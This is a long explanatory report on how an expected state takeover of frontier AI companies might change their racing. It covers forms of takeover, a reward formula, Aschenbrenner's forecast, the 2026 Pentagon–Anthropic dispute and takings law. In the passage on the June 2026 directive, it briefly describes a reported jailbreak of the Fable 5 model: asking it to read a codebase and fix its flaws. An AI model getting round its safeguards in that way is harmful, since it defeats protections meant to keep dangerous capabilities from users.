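# Expected government takeover of AGI projects and its effect on racing between companies

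## What counts as a government takeover of an AI company?

A government takeover of an AI company is any act by which a state gains ownership of the company or the final say over its most advanced models. The United States has not nationalized any of its leading AI companies, but some people inside and outside those companies expect a state to take over around the time one of them builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A company that expects a state to take the rewards of building AGI first may see less reason to hurry now, or more.

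AGI has no settled definition. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of how a government might run such a project, uses a stricter definition than the one above, requiring AI to compete with humans in every cognitive domain. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their unreleased models, cites estimates from company heads and independent experts that AGI could arrive by 2030.

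Only a few companies, known as frontier companies, build the most capable AI models. Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, named Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as the leaders on almost every general assessment. Their leads over one another are small. In early 2026, the blogger jhallard observed in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that rankings on the public leaderboards change within weeks, if not days, and put the American lead over Chinese developers at about seven months. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the small number of firms makes the industry easy for a state to monitor. It presumably also makes the industry easier to take over than one with thousands of firms.

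Here, a company is racing if it changes its behavior because its rivals are close. It may spend more on chips, data centers and researchers, move faster from one model to the next, or spend less on safety, for instance by cutting short pre-release tests for dangerous abilities. These changes often occur together, but they don't have to.

### From reporting duties to full ownership

A government intervention can take a company's profit, its control over its technology, or both, so a single scale from mild to severe leaves out an important distinction.

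| Form | Profit | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Untouched, apart from the cost of complying | Untouched, though the state learns what the company has |
| Control over release | Lost only through blocked or delayed sales | Lost over who may use a model, and when |
| Compelled supply | Mostly kept, since the company still sells | Lost over what the state does with the model |
| Passive state shareholding | Shared in proportion to the stake | Kept |
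| Golden share | Kept | Lost over the decisions that the share covers |
| Majority state shareholding | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Forced merger into a national project | Depends on the terms | Lost over the most advanced models |
| Full state ownership | Lost, less any compensation | Lost |

Reporting duties are the mildest form of government involvement and do not amount to a takeover. A 2023 executive order by President Biden, since revoked, required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. Its June 2026 successor is formally weaker. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, it rejects licensing and sets up a voluntary 30-day process through which companies can give the government access to a model before release. Reporting still matters for the stronger measures further down the table, because a state can hardly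 control a model it does not know about.

Control over release is a larger step, and the United States took it in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The restriction was temporary, and Anthropic kept its shares and its other models throughout. While it lasted, though, the government had the final say over who could use the company's best models, which comes very near the definition at the head of this section. Such an order can also come quickly because, as Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* notes,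 export controls and emergency economic powers need no approval from Congress, whereas nationalization does.

Under compelled supply, the state makes a company sell on terms it has refused. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to do this to Anthropic under the 1950 Defense Production Act. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Hegseth gave it until the end of the week to agree (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). The administration then apparently dropped the threat and, according to Lawfare, instead labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned it across the government. Anthropic lost a customer through the ban but kept its veto over how its models are used, which compelled supply would have removed.

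Shareholding can also separate profit from control almost completely, as two American deals of 2025 show. In August the government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded the company in grants and under a defense program. Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat, no right to information, and a promise to vote with the board on most matters. The government gained a share of future profit but almost no control. Two months earlier, as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel, it had obtained a golden share, which lets its holder overrule all other shareholders on certain questions. Cravath's *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel's Proposed Acquisition* (2025), a law firm's memo that draws on press reports and a post by the commerce secretary, describes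 the share as having no economic benefit. Yet U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters, change its name, send production abroad or close plants early. In November 2025 Trump (2025) used the share to put a Commerce Department lawyer on the company's board.

A majority stake gives the government both ownership and control. In the financial crisis that began in 2008, the U.S. government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for roughly 60 percent of the company, and lost about $10 billion when it sold the shares, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). In early June 2026, President Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies. Whether such a stake would resemble the government's stake in Intel or the one in U.S. Steel matters more than its size.

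A forced merger goes further, by folding the companies' most advanced work into one national project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted such an effort in 2024 and called it The Project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalization, a separate government project and a public-private partnership as other routes for a state that wants its own AGI. A merger can also happen without anyone seizing shares. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of the United States and its allies that would leave private developers legally free to train large models, but would have priority access to the most advanced chips and might eventually get all of them. Developers could then join, or settle for smaller models and for building on what others had made. The legal freedom to stay out would be worth little to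 a company that depends on having the best model. The paper predicts that the number of frontier projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one.

Most people use "nationalization" to mean full state ownership. This gives the state control, but its effect on profit varies, and owners could lose anything from very little to everything. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, point out that a complete buyout would repay investors and so weaken their resistance, and they cite Conrail, the railroad company of 1976, as a precedent. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue for public ownership if investors lose faith in the companies. The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to take the companies and pay the present owners next to nothing, suggesting "$20 and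 bus fare."

### Control without ownership

Cheng and Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, argue against the idea that the US government would gather the whole AI industry into a new Manhattan Project. They use "total nationalization" to mean a government taking full ownership and control of private companies. In "soft nationalization," the companies stay privately owned, but the government uses a wide range of policy tools to increase its control over what they build and who uses it. The essay sorts these tools into thirteen groups. Some, such as inspections and security clearances, are familiar from other industries. Others would involve the government more directly in running a company, by requiring its approval before a large training run (the costly computation that produces a new model), or by giving it a say over customers or seats on the board. Cheng and Katzke expect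 the US government to apply these tools one after another as its security concerns grow, and to turn to total nationalization only as a last resort.

A government can control an AI company without owning it. A government worried about national security wants models for cyber defense, a say over weapons uses, and assurance that China does not get the technology. It can secure each of these through an order or a contract. Ownership would add a long legal and political fight, along with responsibility for a consumer business, which defense ministries have not sought. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes a similar argument from the nuclear case, in which the state sought control over strategic uses but never ownership of the underlying physics.

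In the discussion under the essay, a reader objected that government contracts and some kinds of oversight hardly deserve to be called nationalization, even "soft nationalization", since most industries live with them, and the reply conceded the point. A workable test for a takeover is whether the government has the final say. The Cairo Review describes how American control might escalate in stages. The government would first gain visibility through reporting and testing, then the power to hold back a training run or a release. After that, it would draw companies into classified work and direct part of their capacity. Soft nationalization covers all of these stages, but it becomes a takeover only where the government can refuse permission and the company has to obey.

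### What a company would lose

How much an expected takeover deters a company from racing depends on what the company is racing for. The most obvious reward is money, through profits and more valuable shares. Another is control over the technology, including the freedom to use it in-house. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that companies may have strong reasons to keep their most advanced systems for their own use, above all to automate the research that produces the next system. The third is status or a sense of mission, since people may want to be the ones who built AGI, or may believe the world is safer if they build it instead of others.

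A sense of mission played a large part in the founding of these companies. Schneier and Sanders write that OpenAI and later Anthropic were started by developers who feared what Google or Meta would do with the technology and who presented themselves as more trustworthy. Schneier and Sanders think market incentives have since captured both companies. If so, a threat to profit should matter most to them. Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 suggests otherwise, because the company risked losing the government as a customer to keep two limits on use. But a reputation for principle can also be good for business, so this evidence is hard to interpret.

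The distinction between ownership and control determines which kind of takeover a company will fear. A passive 10% government stake costs investors some money but barely limits a founder's ability to pursue a mission. A golden share with a veto over releases could block the founder's plans while costing investors almost nothing. Shareholders and researchers at the same company may therefore respond quite differently to the same US government announcement.

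### The expected reward for winning

A short formula puts these pieces together:

**expected reward = (1 − q)V + q(cV + R)**

V is the prize, meaning everything that the first company to reach AGI gains over its rivals if no takeover happens. It includes money, control and standing, all measured on one scale, though this is a crude way to measure the last two. The takeover probability q is the company's estimate of the chance that a state takes over the winner. The compensation rate c is the share of the prize that the owners get back after a takeover, or keep in its milder forms. The role value R is what the winner gains from its place in a state-run project, such as contracts, influence and standing. The first half of the formula covers the case without a takeover, in which the winner keeps V. The second half covers the case with one, in which the winner has cV and R.

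Suppose the prize, V, is 100 and the company puts the chance of a takeover at 40 percent. If there is a takeover, it expects to recover half the prize and get a role in the state project worth 10. The expected reward is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (50 + 10) = 84. With no compensation it falls to 64. With full compensation it rises to 104, which is more than the prize, because a takeover would give the company both the full value of the prize and a role in the project.

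The same formula in another arrangement shows when that happens:

**expected reward = V − q[(1 − c)V − R]**

The term in square brackets is the winner's net loss from a takeover, which is the uncompensated part of the prize, (1 − c)V, minus the value of the role, R. A higher chance of takeover makes winning less attractive if this loss is positive and more attractive if R exceeds (1 − c)V.

Compensation law is based on monetary value, so c is lower for a company that also cares about other things. If money accounts for 60 of the 100 points of V and control for the other 40, a state that pays the full market price for the shares returns 60 points, and c is 0.6. A company that wants AGI mainly to decide how people use it would lose almost as much in a generous buyout as in a confiscation.

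The formula gives only the value of winning, so a company must still consider its chance of winning and what happens to the runners-up. The formula also leaves out timing, though a takeover before AGI affects a race differently from one after it. Finally, it treats q as fixed, although a company's own behavior may raise or lower it.

### Expecting a takeover and undergoing one

Since q is a belief, it can change what companies do even if no takeover ever happens. Companies commit money to data centers and set research schedules years ahead based on what they expect, so a widespread expectation of seizure would shape those decisions. A seizure that nobody foresaw would come too late to affect them.

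Some sign of this appeared in the spring of 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources at top AI companies, that the companies were cooperating with a new White House effort on powerful models and saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps." The sources have an interest in looking cooperative, so their account of the companies' motives deserves some caution. But it describes companies making concessions in response to a measure that did not yet exist. The account covers their dealings with the government and does not show whether they raced any less.

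A change in the expected reward can affect spending, speed and safety effort differently. Investors who expect a reward of 64 instead of 100 may provide less money. The company may still work faster with what it has if it thinks it can finish before the state acts. Safety effort could rise or fall. The directive of June 2026 followed a report that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and a company that expects the state to act on such reports has good reason to strengthen its own. But Anthropic had tested those safeguards with the US government and others for thousands of hours in total before the launch, and the directive came anyway. If companies conclude that careful testing doesn't protect them from the state, that reason becomes much weaker.

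## Why do some people expect a takeover, and has it begun?

The best-known forecast of a takeover is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays on the near future of AI, published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI effort by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading American companies to merge into it, Congress to approve trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

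Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, meaning that the government will take over AGI projects whether or not anyone wants it to, but much of the chapter argues that it should. He thinks literal nationalization, with researchers on the military's payroll, is possible but less likely than something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government. Companies would agree to merge more or less "voluntarily." The quotation marks are his, and he also puts them around the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Such a venture would still count as a takeover in this report, because the state would have the final say over the most advanced models.

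In the chapter, Aschenbrenner doesn't discuss how companies would behave if they believed him. He warns that competition could push all of them to rush, but he treats this as a reason for the government to step in. He doesn't ask whether expecting the government to step in would make companies rush more or less.

Aschenbrenner expects the government to treat AGI as it treated the atomic bomb, with long neglect and then a sudden rush. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb in 1939, and the government set up a committee that achieved little. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in funding. The British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December. Because Aschenbrenner predicts a period of neglect, his forecast is hard to refute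 early, since a passive government fits it about as well as an active one. It can still be tested against his dates. He expects the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and The Project to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028.

### The case for a takeover and the objections to it

The argument starts from AGI's military power. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) because AGI systems could do AI research themselves. He thinks a lead of a few months could then be decisive in a war, and that the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. A government that believed this would treat AGI more like a nuclear weapon than like the internet.

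Armies also depend on electricity, explosives, steel and computers, but governments mostly buy them. Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception, and Aschenbrenner notes that private companies make parts for them but may never possess a finished one. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an online essay, uses the examples of electricity, explosives, steel and computers to argue that large-scale nationalization is expensive, and that a state can keep its secrets and its technological lead without it. The comparison works well for technologies that spread gradually and that many firms can supply, but less well for one that could give a country a decisive advantage within months. The disagreement therefore depends on how abruptly AGI would change the balance of power, which the history of other technologies can't settle.

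Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If AGI takes longer, the takeover would presumably come later too, but the reasons for expecting one would remain.

Aschenbrenner's second reason is espionage. He thinks Chinese intelligence could readily steal a private company's algorithms and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure a national program, says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs already. Aschenbrenner doubts that a company can protect itself against a determined state. Adequate security would require extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring and physical protection of data centers, some of which he thinks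 only a government can provide. He thinks security alone is a sufficient reason for The Project, and that the discovery of Chinese infiltration could well help to set it off.

But a government can protect a company without controlling what it builds. Defense contractors already work under government rules on clearances and inspections, and Cheng and Katzke list both among the tools of soft nationalization. State control also doesn't reliably keep spies out. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Merging the companies would also put their secrets in one place, where a single spy could steal more of them. The threat of espionage is therefore a good reason to expect the government to help secure the companies' data centers, but a weaker reason to expect it to take the final say over their models.

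Aschenbrenner also argues that no chief executive should command this much power. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in charge of the nuclear arsenal, and thinks the head of a private lab with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government. He trusts the state more because courts, laws and military norms have restrained it for hundreds of years. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test. He is apparently referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

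This is a view about who ought to hold power, so it supports a forecast only if officials share it and act on it. Aschenbrenner is sure that they will. A merger could also give a president the same dangerous power that Aschenbrenner fears in a chief executive. A government that wants to use AI against its own citizens must now find a company willing to sell it the technology, and a company can refuse. Inside The Project, no independent supplier would be left to refuse. Aschenbrenner replies that nobody restrains the government's use of nuclear weapons by giving private companies their own. How convincing this is depends on how well a country's courts and legislature could restrain a president who had superintelligence, which they have never had to do.

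Aschenbrenner's remaining reason is safety. A company that is ahead could use some of its lead to be cautious, for instance by delaying a training run for three months when safety tests give unclear results. He thinks commercial rivals would have to coordinate to do this, and that at least some of them would put safety aside. He expects ordinary regulation to be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week.

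But a government project would also have a rival. Aschenbrenner wants The Project to beat China, and he says its leader's job is to build AGI fast. In his example of a hard decision, officials are considering the three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. They then have to choose between speed and caution, a choice he doesn't trust companies to make, and he concedes that he isn't confident a government would make it well.

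### Obstacles to a merger

Even if all these reasons are sound, they only give the government a motive, and it would also need the means. Cheng and Katzke think it unlikely that the government could consolidate the industry, for legal, political and practical reasons.

The law limits what a president can do alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act might offer a way around this limit. It lets the executive branch compel companies to accept national defense contracts, and it lets the executive branch control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that a president might use these powers to reserve so much computing capacity for a government project that nobody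 else could train a frontier model. Shareholders would keep their shares, but the companies could no longer compete. A president who tried this would almost certainly face a lawsuit, and the outcome is hard to predict.

The politics are also unfavorable to a takeover, at least under the present administration. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with praise for the industry and a refusal to burden it with regulation. The same month, the administration's former "AI czar," David Sacks, warned against nationalization and called Senator Bernie Sanders' proposal for government equity a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). But Trump himself showed interest in public stakes in the same weeks, so the administration is not united on the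 issue.

A merger would be expensive and awkward. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Google's AI work is part of a much larger business that the government does not want to run. Researchers who dislike the new arrangement can resign, and a company would lose much of its value if they did.

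Aschenbrenner's "voluntary" merger would avoid some of these obstacles, because a government doesn't have to seize a company that agrees to join. But companies would need a strong reason to agree, so the forecast depends a good deal on how much pressure the government can put on them and how they respond. Anthropic's dealings with the government in 2026 provide most of the evidence on this.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

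In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had by then loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its two limits on the use of its Claude models, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion. On February 24, Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until February 27 to accept the new language. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that officials threatened both to use the Defense Production Act and to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk.

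Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told government agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth also ordered military contractors and their partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). That order could have done great damage, since many of the largest technology companies are military contractors. The formal notice, which arrived on March 4, was narrower. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said it covered Claude only where customers used it as a direct part of their military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defense. On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

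The Pentagon had used two different statutes against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin (2026) blocked the government's measures on March 26 while the case went on. Her order still let the Pentagon switch to other AI suppliers by any lawful means. On August 27, she struck down the designation in her case, ruling that it violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. The Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after calling it a risk, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

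In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, though it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). It upheld the designation two to one on September 25. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers. Anthropic petitioned against the ruling on October 13. Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive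 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Most of this was a procurement dispute, although an unusually bitter one. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). The government also tried to cut Anthropic off from other companies, which an ordinary customer could not have done, and Lin regarded the government's conduct as retaliation. But that attempt gave the government no say over what Anthropic built or how its other customers used it. Only the threat to use the Defense Production Act pointed toward a takeover, because the government would then have used the models on its own terms. Hegseth never carried out the threat, though officials reportedly discussed the act again after Anthropic announced its Mythos model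 in the spring.

The government might well treat a company with AGI differently. In February, the Pentagon could do without Anthropic because other companies sold models that were nearly as good. If only one company had AGI, the government would have to do without it or compel that company to cooperate. So the government's decision not to use the Defense Production Act in 2026 gives Anthropic's rivals little reassurance about how it would treat a clear winner. The September ruling also makes it easier for the government to apply softer pressure. If the ruling stands, a company that insists on limits can lawfully be denied the Pentagon's business and officially labeled a security risk. A company that merged under this kind of pressure could appear to have done so voluntarily.

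### The orders of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the executive order on early government access to new models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models," using a classified process that measures their cyber capabilities. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

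The order is ordinary, mild regulation, since companies can decline to take part. Its testing process may be what matters most in the long term. If companies take part, intelligence officials will know which models are the most powerful before the public sees them, which would let the government intervene sooner.

Ten days later, the government intervened far more forcefully. On June 12, Anthropic received the export control directive that led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic gathered that the government had learned of a "jailbreak," a way to get around a model's safeguards, and had received only verbal evidence of it. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that the flaws it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them without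 any jailbreak. It also said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases.

Media reports traced the directive to researchers at Amazon, who had tested Fable after its release and taken their results to the White House. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic, but it also sells rival models. Its researchers may simply have been alarmed by what they found, but the two analysts Roytburg quotes on Amazon's motives stressed that it competes with Anthropic. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal in any model that can write secure code. If the reports are right, a company's chance of facing such an order depends partly on what its competitors tell the government.

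The standoff ended quickly. In late June, the government let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on June 30 Anthropic announced that it could restore access to Fable. It also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, to assign research teams to the government's concerns, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common system for rating jailbreaks. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had earlier asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted.

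The directive restricting access to Anthropic's models is the clearest step toward a takeover so far. For about two and a half weeks, the government decided who could use a leading company's best models, without a new law and without giving the company its reasons in writing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. The directive also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models, which could slow the company's research directly. A ban on release alone would still let a company use its best system for research.

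The episode fits some of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He had listed autonomous hacking of critical systems among the demonstrations that might alarm Washington, and fear of hacking prompted both June orders. A refused request, followed by a compulsory order and a promise of closer cooperation, also resembles his "voluntary" route into The Project. But Anthropic's concessions were small compared with a merger. It gave some early access and staff time, and kept its ownership, its research and its freedom to train the next model. No other company had to join it in a common effort.

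### Proposals and a task force

Several other events have fed talk of nationalization without giving the government any new power over companies. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI." Aschenbrenner's idea had reached a government body within six months. But the commission cannot create such a program, and its recommendation does not show that Congress would fund one or that companies would join.

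Some senators have also proposed that federal agencies explore "potential nationalization" of AI, and Senator Marsha Blackburn has included language on nationalization in draft legislation. A study would not itself nationalize anything, but it could matter in a crisis, when officials have little time and tend to use existing plans. A company that sees the government preparing such plans might reasonably raise its estimate of q, the chance that the state takes over the winner, even if Congress never votes on the draft.

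In October 2026, Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name recalls The Project, but its announced task is to coordinate the government's own AI work. Its other members are the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have. A week earlier, he had announced a voluntary accord under which the companies would largely police themselves, which does not suggest that he planned to take them over.

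So far, the task force is an administrative change. The Manhattan Project also began with a committee that did very little, as Aschenbrenner could reply, but governments form many committees that never grow into anything larger. We would have much better evidence that this one had grown if it controlled a large budget, had authority over computing capacity or could direct company research.

### How China steers its companies

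Aschenbrenner expects China to launch a formidable AGI effort, and a Chinese national project would strengthen the case for an American one. The Chinese government may not need to seize its AI companies, however, because it can already direct them in other ways. Since 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public generative AI that could influence opinion. The Communist Party has cells inside many private firms. In 2021, a state-backed fund took a 1 percent stake in a major Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and gained a board seat.

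The Chinese government can also destroy much of a company's expected reward without taking any shares. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market debut of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. The debut would have been the largest in the world at the time. Founders of Chinese AI companies know that they can keep their businesses and still lose much of the reward they expected.

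Full ownership would add little to this control and could do real harm. A ministry would struggle to match the money and chance of success that private companies offer researchers, and foreign customers may be warier of a model from a state enterprise. Chinese companies also have little prospect of defeating the central government in court over national security, whereas Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and win at least one of its cases. Beijing can therefore get much of what it wants through informal instructions, while Washington might need a statute.

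A perceived military emergency could change this calculation. If the Chinese government believed that a lead of months would be decisive, it might combine its companies' chips and researchers even if that made them somewhat less efficient. Until then, anyone looking only for formal nationalizations would miss most of the state's influence.

### Forecasts from the industry

People close to the American companies disagree about how likely nationalization is. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts, predicted it in early June 2026. He said he had been telling technology leaders for six months "we're going to be nationalized," according to Fortune (2026). Altman has been more doubtful. He said he had thought about nationalization and "it doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory," Futurism reported. Kevin Roose, a host of the technology podcast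 *Hard Fork*, worried that the country was already seeing an early rehearsal for it.

None of these statements includes a probability, and neither executive is disinterested. Karp was urging other technology leaders to take public anger seriously, which gave him a reason to make the danger sound close. Altman has to raise money from investors, who would not want to hear that the government may take over the company they are funding.

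Karp also seems to have had a different cause in mind from Aschenbrenner's. He complained about companies that blame layoffs on AI and see their share prices rise. Fortune's report connected his warning with more than 142,000 technology layoffs in 2026 and a roughly 20 percent fall in employment among young software developers since 2024. A government acting out of anger over jobs could act before AGI, and might target all the leading companies at once. The public takeover that Schneier and Sanders favor would instead follow investors losing confidence.

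These causes affect the reward for winning differently. If the government takes over whichever company reaches AGI first, q applies to the winner and can reduce the value of winning. If it takes over every leading company because of layoffs, the runners-up also lose their independence, so staying behind offers no protection. If it takes over only companies that have run out of money, a company with a successful AGI keeps the reward. A single forecast of "nationalization" combines all three cases, so it is a poor guide to whether a company should race.

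Prediction markets have a similar problem. A market on whether the US government will formally nationalize a company would not have counted the June directive, even though the government controlled access to two leading models for over two weeks. A market that counted any government shareholding would wrongly count a passive stake as a takeover. To estimate q, a company needs separate odds for losing its shares, losing control over who can use its models, and losing control over its research.

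The events of 2026 justify different estimates for these outcomes. The government has not forcibly taken shares in a frontier company or merged any two of them, and the legal and practical obstacles to doing so remain large. Companies temporarily losing control over release looks much more likely, since this has already happened to one company over a flaw it considered minor. The likelihood of government control over research is somewhere in between. The June directive kept some of Anthropic's own staff away from its best models, but left the company to decide what to build next.

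## What would the leading company keep after a takeover?

A company that expects a takeover has to estimate c, the share of the prize that its owners would keep or get back, and R, the value of a place in the state's project. No state has taken over a company that built AGI, so the evidence for both is indirect. American property law gives some idea of c. The best guide to R is what happened to companies that the US government drew into earlier national efforts.

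### Market value on the day of the taking

The Fifth Amendment lets the federal government take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation." Courts rarely second-guess Congress about what counts as a public use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023). If Congress voted to take an AI company, its owners would mostly be disputing the price.

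That price is normally the market value on the day of the taking. In United States v. Miller, a 1943 case about land for a railroad, the U.S. Supreme Court described market value as what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller in cash. The payment is based on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so a government that got a decisive military advantage from AGI would owe nothing extra for it. Courts can also ignore value that property has only for its owner, such as a founder's say over how people use AGI.

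Owners must also bear most of the indirect losses from a taking, though temporary seizures are a partial exception. Justia's *Just Compensation*, a guide to the case law, describes a laundry whose plant the government occupied during the Second World War. The laundry had no other way to serve its customers and had to suspend business, and the Supreme Court made the government pay for the customers the laundry lost. An AI company that the government ran for a year and then returned might have a similar claim, since its customers would have gone to rivals in the meantime.

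Musser (2026) notes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that the government can sometimes take property without compensation in response to an emergency. He discusses this as a possible defense for rules that make AI companies disclose information, and using it to take a whole company would be a much bolder step. But a government that seized an AGI project would almost certainly call the situation an emergency.

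### A seizure without Congress

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the steel case that President Truman lost, protects owners in a different way. According to the syllabus, his seizure order rested on no specific statute. An owner who wins such a case gets the company back, which is usually better than compensation.

The owners of an AI company might lose their lead even if a court returned the company to them. Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills in April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him on June 2. A steel mill is worth about as much after two months of government control as before. But a government that held an AI company for two months could copy its model weights and learn its research methods, and returning the company would not make them secret again.

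A president also needs Congress to provide the money, because federal agencies have to keep the cost of a taking within their budgets and none has a trillion dollars available. If Congress provides it, the government can move quickly. It files a declaration of taking, deposits its own estimate of the price with a court, and can take possession at once. The two sides argue over the price afterward, and the owners can end up with less than the deposit. In Miller, three of the landowners received $850 each in advance, a jury then awarded them less, and the Supreme Court made them repay the difference.

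### Value that the government creates

Miller also limits what owners can gain from a project they see coming. In August 1937, the government committed to a dam in California that would flood a railroad, and one likely route for the replacement line crossed the landowners' property. A settlement called Boomtown grew up in the area. When the government took the land in December 1938, the owners wanted to be paid its full value on that date. The Court excluded any increase since August 1937 that came from the project, because owners should not profit by speculating on what the government would have to pay.

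The U.S. Supreme Court extended this principle to wartime demand in *United States v. Cors* (1949). Cors had bought a worn-out tug from the Coast Guard in March 1942 for $2,875 and spent about $5,700 on repairs. The government requisitioned it that October and offered $9,000. A lower court put the market value at $15,500, including $5,000 it attributed to the wartime shipping boom and the government's need for vessels. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the government didn't have to pay for the part of the increase that its own need had created, which the majority called "hold-up value." It sent the case back because nobody had worked out how large that part was. Cors could still claim for his repairs, and the majority accepted that a general rise in prices or earnings should count.

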